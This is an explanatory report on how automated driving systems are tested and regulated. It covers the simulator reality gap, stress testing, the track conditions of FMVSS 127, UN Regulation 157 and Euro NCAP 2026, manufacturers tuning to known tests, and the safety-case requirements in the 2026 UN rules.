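*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of simulator error. False confidence occurs when the simulator is easier than reality and misses failures, which can put an unsafe car on the road. False alarms are simulated failures that don't happen on the road, and they waste engineers' time.

How realistic a simulator has to be depends on its purpose. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that, according to engineers at several companies, a simulator can be good enough to test planning but unsuitable for testing perception, because shadows, reflections and sensor behavior are hard to reproduce. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared pure simulation, two mixtures of real and virtual testing, and fully real runs, using a small vehicle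 with a camera and lidar. Some failures appeared in one setting but not in another, which the study traced to differences in how the vehicle moved, what it perceived or how it behaved.

Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check of whether near misses are about as frequent in simulation as on the road, which they illustrate with invented numbers. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones, or 2.25%. The engineers want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points, but the data support only 83% confidence. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises this to 91%. The engineers then improve the simulator so that it produces near misses in 2.9% of runs, and it passes the check.

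A failed check is good evidence that the simulator is wrong or that the road sample was unusual. A pass is weaker evidence that the simulator is right, especially about rare failures. Suppose the car has no crashes in 500 road scenarios and none in 50,000 simulated ones. The results agree, but the road runs are compatible with a crash in up to 0.6% of scenarios, so the simulator could be missing as many as 300 crashes in its 50,000. Equal failure rates can also come from different failures, such as late braking on the road and bad steering in the simulator.

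Agreement with real runs in one condition is also weak evidence of agreement in another. A simulator that matches hundreds of real runs on dry roads may still have unrealistic fog, and checking its fog requires real runs in fog. This limits any rule that accepts simulation as evidence, because real runs are scarcest in the conditions where simulation would save the most time.

A few real runs can still be useful if engineers choose them well. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a method that starts with failures found in a simulator, tries some of them on the target system, and uses the differences to correct its predictions and choose the next tests. In experiments with driving, robot arms and four-legged robots, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. However, the number of failures found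 this way is not a failure rate for ordinary use.

### Searching for failures that nobody listed

Unlike the weighting described so far, stress testing doesn't require knowing each condition's share of use, because its aim is to make the system fail. *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems*, from Carnegie Mellon's robotics engineering center (NREC), describes the center's tool, which feeds abnormal inputs into the software until it behaves unsafely. The inputs include out-of-range sensor readings and values that make the program divide by zero. Engineers can run the tool on a single component without its source code.

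A tool that searches for failures may find ones that would almost never happen in use. Adaptive stress testing tries to find the most likely ones. At each step of a simulation, a learning program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a small measurement error. The program receives a reward for making the system fail, and a larger one if the disturbances were probable. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a prominent early use, in which researchers looked for the most likely flight paths that would end in a mid-air collision despite a prototype collision-avoidance system.

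Another approach starts from a real trip and changes it gradually. MazraehKhatiri (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, first reproduced a real drone flight past a cargo container. A search program adjusted the size, position and angle of a simulated obstacle until the drone flew nearly the same path. In a search from one initial guess, the largest distance between the real and simulated paths fell from 6.87 m to 1.14 m. But repeated searches ended with different obstacles, so a matching path doesn't prove that the simulated scene is the same as the real one.

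In a second experiment, MazraehKhatiri began with a simulated flight in which the drone passed a building at a safe distance of 3.36 m. The program added another obstacle and moved it to bring the drone closer to a collision. It needed about 37 attempts on average. In the arrangements it found, the drone hit an obstacle in 25% of flights and came within 1.5 m of one in 84%. ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of four-legged inspection robots, adapted the method and found weaknesses that its manual tests had missed. The company now uses the method to check software before release.

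The 25% is the drone's crash rate in an arrangement the program picked for being dangerous, not its crash rate in use. Estimating the crash rate in use from it would require knowing how often drones meet two obstacles placed like that. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, since the system may be safe or the search may have missed the conditions that cause failures.

These searches can vary only what their designers made variable. MazraehKhatiri's program can move, turn and resize obstacles and change the drone's route, but it can't reveal that low sun blinds the camera. The Michigan simulation generates many combinations of traffic, all in fair weather. As with the delivery vehicle's fog and snow, reweighting the results can't give a crash rate for a foggy city.

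Driving on real roads can still reveal a condition that nobody listed, such as road salt on a camera lens. Once engineers have seen it, they can reproduce it on a track and test it hundreds of times.

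## How are fixed official tests designed, and which conditions do they leave out?

An official test has to stay the same for years so that carmakers know what to build for and an authority can treat them all alike. Engineers looking for rare failures, by contrast, change their tests whenever they learn of a new danger. The designers of an official test choose one situation and describe it precisely enough for two laboratories to stage it the same way. Rain, fog and low sun are hard to reproduce exactly, which is a strong reason to leave them out.

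### The parts of a prescribed test

The US rule on automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, includes a test with a child who walks out from behind parked cars. These details come from eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the government's online edition of its regulations:

| Part of the test | Hidden-child test in FMVSS 127 |
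|---|---|
| Maneuver | The car drives straight ahead at a steady speed |
| Target | A child dummy crosses from the right at 5 km/h, from behind two parked dummy cars |
| Speed | Any speed from 10 to 50 km/h |
| Weather and light | Daylight, 0–40 °C, wind up to 15 mph, no rain or fog |
| Surface | Dry, even pavement with a set level of grip |
| Number of runs | Not specified |
| Pass mark | The car warns its driver, brakes by itself and does not touch the dummy |

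A single contact at any speed in the range counts as a failure. This standard is strict, but passing is still weak evidence of a low failure rate if testers make only a few runs.

### Repeatability and realism

The road surface strongly affects the result of this test. The parked cars hide the child until about 1.6 seconds before the car would reach the child. At 50 km/h, the car is then 22 m away. By the stopping-distance formula in the NIST study, it needs just under 10 m to stop on the test surface, which has a friction coefficient of 1.02. That leaves about 0.9 seconds to recognize the child and apply the brakes. On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.6, braking takes nearly 17 m and leaves only 0.4 seconds. A car that needs 0.8 seconds would pass the official test but hit a child on the wet road at about 29 km/h. These figures are approximate because the standard measures grip with a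 reference tire rather than the car's own.

A regulator could test on a wet track, but the results would then depend on the water depth and pavement texture as well as on the car. Artificial rain is even harder to control, because its intensity can vary so much across a single lane. If one car stopped in time and another didn't, the water might explain the difference, and a maker facing a recall could argue that it did. Testing on dry pavement avoids this problem but covers only the easier part of the operational profile.

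### What FMVSS 127 requires by day and after dark

The standard covers cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. Their braking systems must operate at speeds up to 145 km/h (90 mph) when a crash with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and up to 73 km/h (45 mph) for a pedestrian. Whether the car avoids the crash is tested only at lower speeds. The car must avoid a stopped vehicle without help from the driver at any speed between 10 and 80 km/h. In a separate test at 70 to 100 km/h, the tester also brakes moderately, one second after the warning. Above 100 km/h, the system must brake, but there is no test of whether it brakes hard enough.

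All the tests with a vehicle ahead take place in daylight. After dark, the car must avoid an adult dummy that walks across from the right, stands in the lane, or walks along the lane in the same direction as the car. Testers run each of these with low beams and again with high beams. They test the hidden child and an adult who crosses from the left at 8 km/h only in daylight.

"Daylight" means at least 2,000 lux at the road surface, and "dark" means no more than 0.2 lux. Dusk, dawn and streets with lamps mostly fall between the two, so the standard has no test for them. A car that passes in near-total darkness may still fail on a lit street.

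To keep the sun from interfering with the camera, the standard also bars testers from driving within 25 degrees of directly toward or away from the sun when it is less than 15 degrees above the horizon. They may not test during precipitation or when fog, smoke or ash affects visibility. The pavement must be free of debris, large cracks and dips, and must slope by no more than 1%. The sensors must be clean. No bridge or sign may hang over the track, and nothing except the test equipment may stand within 7.4 m of the car's path.

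These limits apply to the legal duty as well as to the tests. The system has to operate "under the conditions specified in S6", the part of the standard that excludes rain and fog, so a system that switched off whenever it rained could apparently comply. A separate clause requires a warning light when the system malfunctions, including when something blocks a sensor, but it doesn't mention rain or fog. Makers can exceed the minimum, as two of the three cars in AAA's spray tests did.

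### The proposed delay

These tests are hard even in fair weather. NHTSA's 24 November 2026 release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reports that cars from the 2025 model year had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency proposes to move the compliance deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for large makers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. The proposal is open for public comment, so the 2029 date remains in the regulation for now.

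NHTSA adopted the standard in May 2024. Carmakers asked it to reconsider, and in November it made small changes, clarifying the rules for warning signals and correcting an error in the hidden-pedestrian test (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The carmakers' main trade group sued in January 2025, and the court has kept the case on hold since February, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

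The trade group calls the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology, and objects in particular to the requirement that cars avoid hitting a vehicle ahead when travelling at 62 mph. It also predicts that cars will brake erratically and confuse drivers. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in French, includes both these objections and NHTSA's earlier estimate that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year and cost $354 million a year. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that considers the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

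The proposal would also clarify how far a test speed may deviate from its target and add a procedure for checking the malfunction warning. The procedure would fill a gap, because a car that detects that its sensors aren't working can at least warn the driver. None of the announced changes would add a test in rain or fog.

### UN Regulation 157: the authority chooses the numbers

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car within its lane until they ask the driver to take over. The systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

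The regulation lists situations but leaves most of the numbers to the authority that approves the car. When testing how the car responds to another vehicle cutting in, for example, the authority decides how close that vehicle comes and how fast each vehicle is moving. Guidance in the regulation sorts cut-ins by how hard the automated car must brake. A crash is "avoidable" if braking at less than 5 m/s² would prevent it, and "unavoidable" if even 7.6 m/s² would not. Authorities must include difficult cases between these limits. They must also cover unavoidable crashes to check that the system does not abandon its normal strategy, although the maker may sometimes show this with documents instead of a test.

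The regulation lets testers work in any conditions in which the system can be activated, as long as the track has enough grip for the maneuver. Unlike FMVSS 127, it has no list of forbidden weather. An authority could therefore test in rain if the system's operational design domain (ODD) includes rain, but it could also wait for a dry day. The maker then has to convince the authority that the car stays under control in the untested conditions, through an audit of the maker's documents and methods.

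A system rated for 130 km/h must detect road users at least 150 m ahead, and one rated for 90 km/h at least 75 m ahead. By these figures, if fog cut a car's sensor range from 150 m to 75 m, the car would have to slow to 90 km/h. On a slippery road it would have to go slower still, because the figures assume it can brake at 5 m/s². The regulation requires the system to detect such conditions and to slow down, hand control back or not start. The maker describes how the system does this, and auditors assess the description.

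This audit covers conditions that a dry track can't, but its value depends on the auditors, who spot-check selected hazards rather than repeat the maker's whole analysis. Makers may use simulation to support their case, but not to replace the required track and road tests. The UN's 2026 rules on automated driving rely much more on this kind of evidence.

### Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) publishes safety ratings for car buyers. The rating is voluntary, so a car with a poor score can still go on sale (ETSC, *Euro NCAP*, 2026). Euro NCAP can therefore set tests that many cars fail. Its changes for 2026 are the largest since it introduced the overall rating in 2009, according to Euro NCAP (2025).

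Some of the changes address the difference between a test track and ordinary driving. Palao, Schram and colleagues, in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, say that the goal is to move beyond performance "under idealized test conditions". Testers now use a wider range of values in each scenario and add "robustness layers", variations meant to represent the uncertainties of real use. For frontal collisions, Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) includes changes in speed and starting position.

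The main protocol, Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), still prescribes a test track and weather conditions. It combines predictions of a car's performance with physical tests that verify them. MathWorks, whose software simulates the protocol's scenarios, lists most of them as daytime only. It lists four groups of pedestrian scenarios as both day and night, including one in which a child steps out from behind an obstruction. FMVSS 127 tests that scenario only in daylight.

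Euro NCAP has also moved one check from the test track to public roads, where testers now see whether a car displays the correct speed limit. ETSC, a European road safety group, welcomes this because the speed-assistance function depends on that information. Real roads may have faded signs or roadworks that a test track lacks, but two cars will not encounter exactly the same ones.

The three sets of tests treat the surroundings as follows:

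| Test | Varied | Held fixed or within limits | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 | Day and dark, headlamp beams | Dry, level, high-grip pavement; temperature; wind; clean sensors | Rain, snow, fog, low sun near the car's line of travel, dusk, lit streets |
| UN Regulation 157 | Road curvature; weather and light if the authority chooses | Enough grip for the maneuver | Conditions in which the system can't be activated; the audit covers others that go untested |
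| Euro NCAP 2026 (frontal) | Day and night for some pedestrian scenarios, obstructed views | Track and weather, as the protocol prescribes | Darkness in most scenarios |

### Self-certification and type approval

Under FMVSS 127, a carmaker certifies that its own car meets the standard and may then sell it without NHTSA's approval. NHTSA can later buy the same model, run the tests and require a recall if the car fails. It can also act on a dangerous defect that no standard covers, but the evidence for that usually comes from cars already on the road. The current inquiry into the Tesla Cybercab concerns this kind of self-certification.

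Self-certification can still keep a car off the market. In the notice quoted in *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, the agency worries that makers may be unable to certify some cars under the present timetable, which would make it illegal to sell them. The maker itself would decide not to sell, and it would face a recall if it falsely certified a car.

UN Regulation 157 uses type approval. The maker submits a representative car and a file describing the system, including its operational design domain (ODD), hazard analysis and test results. A technical service carries out or witnesses the tests and simulates a fault in at least one component to see how the car reacts. The authority can refuse approval before the car is sold, so it can check the file for untested dangers, such as a sensor icing up. NHTSA would normally have to wait for a failed test or a problem on the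 road.

Under type approval, one careless authority could let a poor system into many countries, because countries that apply the regulation recognize each other's approvals. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation. A fixed test limits this risk because another country can repeat a test more easily than an audit.

### Tuning to a known test

Manufacturers work hardest on the conditions that decide whether they pass. Suppose a company has two versions of its braking software. Version A hits the target in 1% of emergency stops on dry roads and 30% on wet roads. Version B hits it in 4% on dry roads and 10% on wet roads. If a fifth of emergency stops happen on wet roads, B is safer overall, failing in 5.2% of stops compared with 6.8% for A. But in an official test of 20 dry runs with no contact allowed, A has an 82% chance of passing and B only 44%. A company that chose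 the version more likely to pass would therefore release the more dangerous one, even if it had no intention of cheating.

Some companies cheat on official tests. Volkswagen's diesel software detected the official emissions test and switched on full pollution controls only then, as US regulators revealed in 2015. Braking software could in principle recognize a standard dummy. AAA's night runs with high-visibility clothing show that changing the dummy's appearance can affect the results, but they don't show that any maker tuned its system to the usual dummy.

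Varying the test makes tuning harder. Under FMVSS 127 a maker can't prepare for 40 km/h alone, because NHTSA may pick any speed in the range. Checking a random sample of a maker's predicted results has a similar effect. If a maker predicts the results of 200 cases and overstates its car's performance in ten, testers who check 20 cases at random have a 66% chance of catching at least one of the ten. But neither method helps with a condition that stays fixed, so software tuned to dry pavement at every speed would still pass.

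A maker could also pass braking tests by making the car brake at the slightest sign of an obstacle. FMVSS 127 guards against this with two false-alarm tests at 80 km/h, one over a steel plate and one through a 4.5 m gap between parked cars. Both take place in daylight on a clear, straight course. Truck drivers quoted by Land Line describe false braking caused by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a curve. The standard does not cover trucks that heavy, but a car with the same faults could pass both tests.

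### The case for fixed tests

A fixed test requires far less driving than the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation. A small team can run it before any customer drives the car and repeat it after a software update. Because every car faces the same dummy on the same kind of surface, a difference between two cars' results is much easier to attribute to the cars than it would be on public roads.

The result of a fixed test is also hard to dispute. It depends only on whether the car touched the dummy, so the maker can't object that the human benchmark was wrong or that a safety driver intervened too early. A regulator can enforce such a rule against a large company with good lawyers. An argument that a system is "acceptably safe" leaves much more room for disagreement.

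Voluntary promises don't give buyers the same assurance. In 2016, twenty carmakers promised to fit automatic braking to nearly all their US vehicles, and by the end of 2023 each had fitted it to at least 95%. Boursorama reports critics' objection that without regulation, nobody can guarantee that these systems work well. A car with automatic braking can still fail to stop for a pedestrian at night.

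Authorities can also add conditions once they know which ones matter. Cars have become much better at braking for pedestrians in the dark since IIHS began its nighttime ratings. Better sensors might have brought some of that improvement anyway, but the ratings gave carmakers a reason to improve braking in the dark. A wet-road test could encourage similar work on performance in rain, even if it used only one depth of water and one kind of pavement.

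## What do safety-case rules ask for in place of a fixed test?

Rules for automated driving systems (ADS) ask the maker for a safety case, which is an argument that the system is acceptably safe. The authority examines that argument and may still run tests of its own. The rules take this approach because a fixed set of tests would have to cover too many conditions. For emergency braking, which deals with one kind of event, a regulator could add tests for wet roads, fog, and fog on a wet road, and the list might stay manageable. A driverless car does everything a driver does, so its regulator would also need tests for roadworks, floods, police officers directing traffic and thousands of combinations.

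Britain has required operators of offshore oil platforms to write safety cases since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator of a complicated installation usually knows its dangers better than an inspector with a checklist, and the same is true of a company that builds a driving system.

Regulators also lack agreed pass marks for automated driving. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US carmakers' trade group, cites NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for such standards do not yet exist. In United Nations meeting reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative describes the new UN rules as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

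### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has three parts. The claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. The evidence consists of test results, analyses and records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose the maker of the delivery vehicle claims that it fails no more than 6 times per 100,000 km in rain of up to 10 mm per hour. A short safety case might divide the claim like this:

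| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detects obstacles in time to stop | It did so in rain equivalent to 10 mm/h, on a wet surface | Track runs, with the artificial rain converted to natural rain | The artificial drops were too small |
| It fails rarely enough | A long record without failures limits the plausible failure rate | 50,000 km in rain without a failure | Most of the distance was in drizzle |
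| It stops driving in heavier rain | A rain sensor triggers a stop at 10 mm/h | Sensor readings compared with rain gauges | The sensor reads low |
| The claim stays true after sale | The maker would notice a rise in failures | Monthly counts of failures and of distance in rain | An update changes the software |

By the 3/n rule, 50,000 km without a failure gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 6 failures per 100,000 km, which is the rate in the claim. But suppose 48,000 km were driven in drizzle below 2 mm per hour. The other 2,000 km give a bound of 150 failures per 100,000 km for rain between 2 and 10 mm per hour, which is 25 times the claimed rate. The argument fails because the claim covers steady rain and nearly all the evidence comes from drizzle, even though the evidence and arithmetic are correct.

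Safety engineers call a reason like this a defeater. An assessor will find this one quickly by asking for the distance at each rainfall intensity, because the total doesn't show it. An inaccurate rain sensor could be another defeater. If it reads 20% low, the vehicle will keep driving until the rain reaches 12.5 mm per hour.

### The standards behind a safety case

Four published standards help makers fill in these parts. ISO 34503 covers how to describe the operational design domain (ODD). According to iTeh's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, a catalog entry for the standard, it specifies a hierarchy of operating conditions and a format for defining an ODD with them. The hierarchy's main branches are scenery, environmental conditions and moving elements such as traffic. A maker can use the standard to replace "light rain" with a rainfall limit that another company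 would read the same way. The standard doesn't set a minimum range of conditions, so an ODD that excludes all rain is as valid as one that includes cloudbursts.

ISO 34502 is a framework for choosing test scenarios. It groups the causes of dangerous situations by whether they affect perception, traffic or control of the vehicle. Fog affects perception, a car cutting in is a traffic disturbance, and a slippery road affects control. This helps engineers look for cases systematically, but they also have to combine causes from different groups, as in the earlier example of a truck in fog on a slippery road.

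ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera dazzled by a low sun or software that has never learned to recognize an overturned truck. Malfunctions, such as a failed circuit, fall under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 classifies situations by whether the engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. If the delivery vehicle's engineers know that low sun blinds its camera, low sun is a known hazardous condition. They can add a radar, restrict the ODD or slow the vehicle down, and then test whether the hazard is gone.

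Road salt drying on the camera lens is an unknown hazardous condition until somebody discovers it. Engineers look for such conditions through varied road driving, searches in simulation and reports from vehicles in service. They can't count the conditions they haven't found, but they can record how often they find a new one. If they drive 100,000 km in rain without finding any, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 3 new discoveries per 100,000 km in similar rain. The bound doesn't apply to rain in a city where they haven't driven.

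UL 4600, which the American standards organization UL first published in 2020, covers the safety case as a whole. It lists topics and common mistakes that the argument must address, but prescribes no particular test and sets no pass mark for the vehicle. It also calls for independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim is no longer true. For the rain claim, one indicator could be the number of times the vehicle was still driving when a nearby gauge read more than 10 mm per hour.

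### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules with the same technical requirements for systems at Level 3 and above. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is a template that other countries, including the United States, can turn into national law. Most public comment concerns the January 2026 draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) lists the last changes before adoption, which were mainly to numbering and wording, with some to fallback and data recording.

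The draft global regulation mainly requires that the system be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It also sets an unqualified rule that the system's driving must not cause a collision. No test could prove that a system meets this rule, because the upper bound on the failure rate, 3/n, never reaches zero. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls the rule unachievable and wants national versions of the regulation to rely on unreasonable risk instead.

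The maker must run a safety management system that covers development, production, deployment and the years after sale. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that this includes periodic independent audits, internal and external. Under proposed guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority would inspect the company rather than the car, checking that its safety policy recognizes the risks of its work, sets out who is responsible and explains how staff take part in a culture of safety. The trade group objects that regulating processes does not establish a minimum level of safety, which is true, but an audit also gives the authority access to the company's test records.

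**Credible test environments.** Makers must combine virtual, track and real-world testing and show that each is a credible source of evidence. The requirements for simulation cover even the qualifications of the people who use the tools, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers too detailed. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or more tests if they doubt the results. A maker that relies on simulated fog should therefore expect to explain how it compared that fog with real fog. The draft doesn't say how many real runs would be enough.

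The safety case is a document that describes the system and its safety concept, then sets out the claims, arguments and evidence. Someone independent has to review it. A type approval authority then assesses it under the UN Regulation, while the assessor under the GTR depends on the country, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Under the draft, the authority also decides whether to run confirmatory tests on a track or a public road, and largely chooses the scenarios. Industry dislikes this uncertainty, but it makes tuning a car to the test much harder than a fixed procedure does.

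**In-service monitoring.** After sale, the maker has a legal duty to collect and report failures. According to Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organization, the draft sets out three kinds of report: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and periodic reports on wider trends. The criteria include injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires towing. The trade group complains that a person who gets a bandage at a pharmacy might count as injured, and that a car may need towing because of slight damage to a sensor. Reports of such minor events would be poor evidence about deaths, but they could reveal a change in the failure rate sooner than reports of severe crashes alone.

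Vehicles must also carry a data recorder for automated driving, so that investigators can establish whether the system was active and what it did.

### What the rules require about weather and light

The draft's main requirement about weather and light is that the maker describe them. According to Sidley, the ODD description must cover weather and lighting as well as places, road types, speed limits and traffic. The draft contains no quantitative performance requirements, so it sets no rainfall, visibility distance or light level that every system must handle, and a maker may leave rain out of the ODD altogether.

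The safety case must still cover rain even if the ODD excludes it. The system has to manage the boundaries of its ODD and, where necessary, bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which usually means a safe stop. A robotaxi approved only for dry roads must therefore respond safely when a shower begins halfway through a trip. Inside Global Tech predicts that regulators will audit whether the maker's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. In most cities, those conditions include sudden showers.

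The UN rules require a maker that wants its vehicles to operate in rain to justify this with evidence, whereas FMVSS 127 leaves rain out. But two makers can describe "rain" differently, and one may have tested far more of it than the other. The draft gives no guidance on how many scenarios are enough, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns of an "infinite test space".

The same group argues that makers have good reason to define the ODD precisely, because a loose definition increases the validation they have to do. They have this incentive only if the assessor demands evidence for the whole stated ODD. If the assessor accepts evidence from drizzle for a claim about "rain", the loose definition gives the maker a larger market without more validation.

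An ODD also leaves out some things that affect safety. According to a proposed correction to the guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an ODD does not include a definition of traffic behavior. Late braking by other drivers in the wet, for example, would have to be covered elsewhere in the safety case.

A British paper from September 2026, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, lists open questions about safe stops, including what one class of system should record after it leaves its operational design domain (ODD). Without that record, nobody can calculate how far vehicles drove in conditions they were not designed for.

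### When the rules take effect

UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected start date roughly a month away, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. A country can also accept the regulation but choose not to apply it from that date.

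The guidance on interpreting the rules will probably come later. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as a possible adoption date. The guidance explains the requirements without adding new ones, so authorities can start work without it, but the first to do so may interpret the same sentence differently.

The GTR has been on the UN's register since the June vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that vote as a consensus of 12 members, including the United States, China, the European Union and Japan. The GTR has no legal force by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to begin incorporating all or part of the GTR, or to give written reasons if it decides that it can't.

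China published its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. China's representative had told a UN meeting in January that the national rules would build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

The European Union already has rules for approving fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) and amended in March 2026. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN Regulation to its approval system soon, with Japan and South Korea likely to follow. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the new UN rules to help remove obstacles to automated vehicles in Britain.

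The United States voted for the GTR, but Sidley thinks the country almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations. Federal vehicle standards must be objective, and a duty to write a convincing argument is hard to express as an objective standard. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on the safety case and safety management. The comment period runs until July 2027.

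California has gone further than the federal government. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires most makers to test for at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads, with a driver aboard, "throughout the intended operational design domain" before they apply to deploy. California DMV's 2025 *Proposed Regulatory Text Article 3.8* also called for a safety case with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The mileage alone would prove little, because even with no crashes in 50,000 miles, the upper bound on the crash rate would be 60 per million miles, about 30 times the rate of reported crashes for human drivers in RAND's study. If 5% of the distance were in rain, only 2,500 miles would test the system in those conditions.

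### Who chooses the claim and the threshold?

In the delivery vehicle's safety case, the maker chose the 10 mm limit, the acceptable failure rate and the tests. Critics of safety cases object to this freedom. Under a fixed test, the company doesn't set its own pass mark, although the test may leave out rain.

The UN benchmark is a competent and careful driver, but much of how to define that driver is left open. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a proposal under which makers would explain how they determine and apply the benchmark, with no single approach presumed better. Their choice can determine whether a system appears safer than human drivers. In San Francisco, a system with 7 police-reported crashes per million miles would have a higher crash rate than the citywide human average of 5.86, but a lower one than Chen and colleagues' figure of 8.08 for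 human drivers in the places where Waymo drives. Both human figures include drunk and reckless drivers, so a careful driver's rate should be lower.

The maker can select its evidence too. Suppose a vehicle fails in 5% of wet-braking tests, and its maker runs five separate series of 50 tests. Each series has about an 8% chance of containing no failures, so there is a 33% chance that at least one will be perfect. A safety case that presented only the perfect series would look convincing, and every result in it would be genuine.

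An assessor needs data and skill to find such problems. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases at the depth the draft expects, though the group has an interest in saying this because it opposes review before sale in the United States. Consumer Reports, which wants more review, fears that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if the US adds them to self-certification. Both expect problems if no competent assessor reads the safety case, but the trade group would rely on documentation checks, audits and enforcement after sale, while Consumer Reports wants independent evaluation of the safety claims.

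"End-to-end" driving systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, will be especially hard to assess. Japan has asked the UN group to consider them. In a conventional safety case, the maker might argue separately that the camera detects a pedestrian and that the planning software then brakes. With a single model, the maker may be unable to separate those steps, so the safety case has to rely more on tests of the whole car, which makes the choice of test conditions even more important.

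The regulation's text also has gaps. A British paper of September 2026 identifies requirements with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. One authority might closely examine a requirement that has no assessment provision, while another might not examine it at all.

A safety case can fail when the people who should be checking its argument rely on a good record instead. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year flying record was safe anyway.

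### Audits, independent review and monitoring

Auditors can detect selective evidence if they can see all of the maker's test records. In the wet-braking example, an auditor who compares the safety case with the track bookings would find the other four series. This comparison takes much less expertise than judging a neural network. Requiring the maker to choose the test plan and pass mark before the first run would also help.

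Independent review could catch weaker arguments, but the January draft did not say whether the reviewer must come from outside the company or what qualifications they need. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants to allow internal reviewers who are organizationally separate from the developers. These reviewers would know the system well but share an employer with the people whose work they criticize. AAMVA (2026), which represents the state officials who license US drivers and vehicles, wants third-party review and public summaries of safety cases. Outsiders could use a summary to ask what rainfall a claim about rain covers and how far the vehicle drove in it, though they couldn't verify the claim from the summary.

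Monitoring tests the claim directly, whoever wrote the argument. Suppose the 500 delivery vehicles in one city drive 16% of their distance in rain, and nearly all of that distance is in rain below the 10 mm limit. They then drive about 168,000 km in rain in an average week. They would have about 10 failures a week in rain at the claimed rate and about 30 at three times that rate, so the operator would notice the difference within weeks. But if only one failure in a thousand injures somebody, there would be about one injury every two years at the claimed rate and three every two years at the higher rate. Telling those rates apart could take many years, and people would be hurt in the meantime.

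Indicators based on near misses might shorten the wait. In October 2026, the European Commission told the UN group about tests of such indicators on a large American collection of everyday driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best indicator, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The drivers were human, so makers would have to check that the same signs precede an automated vehicle's crashes.

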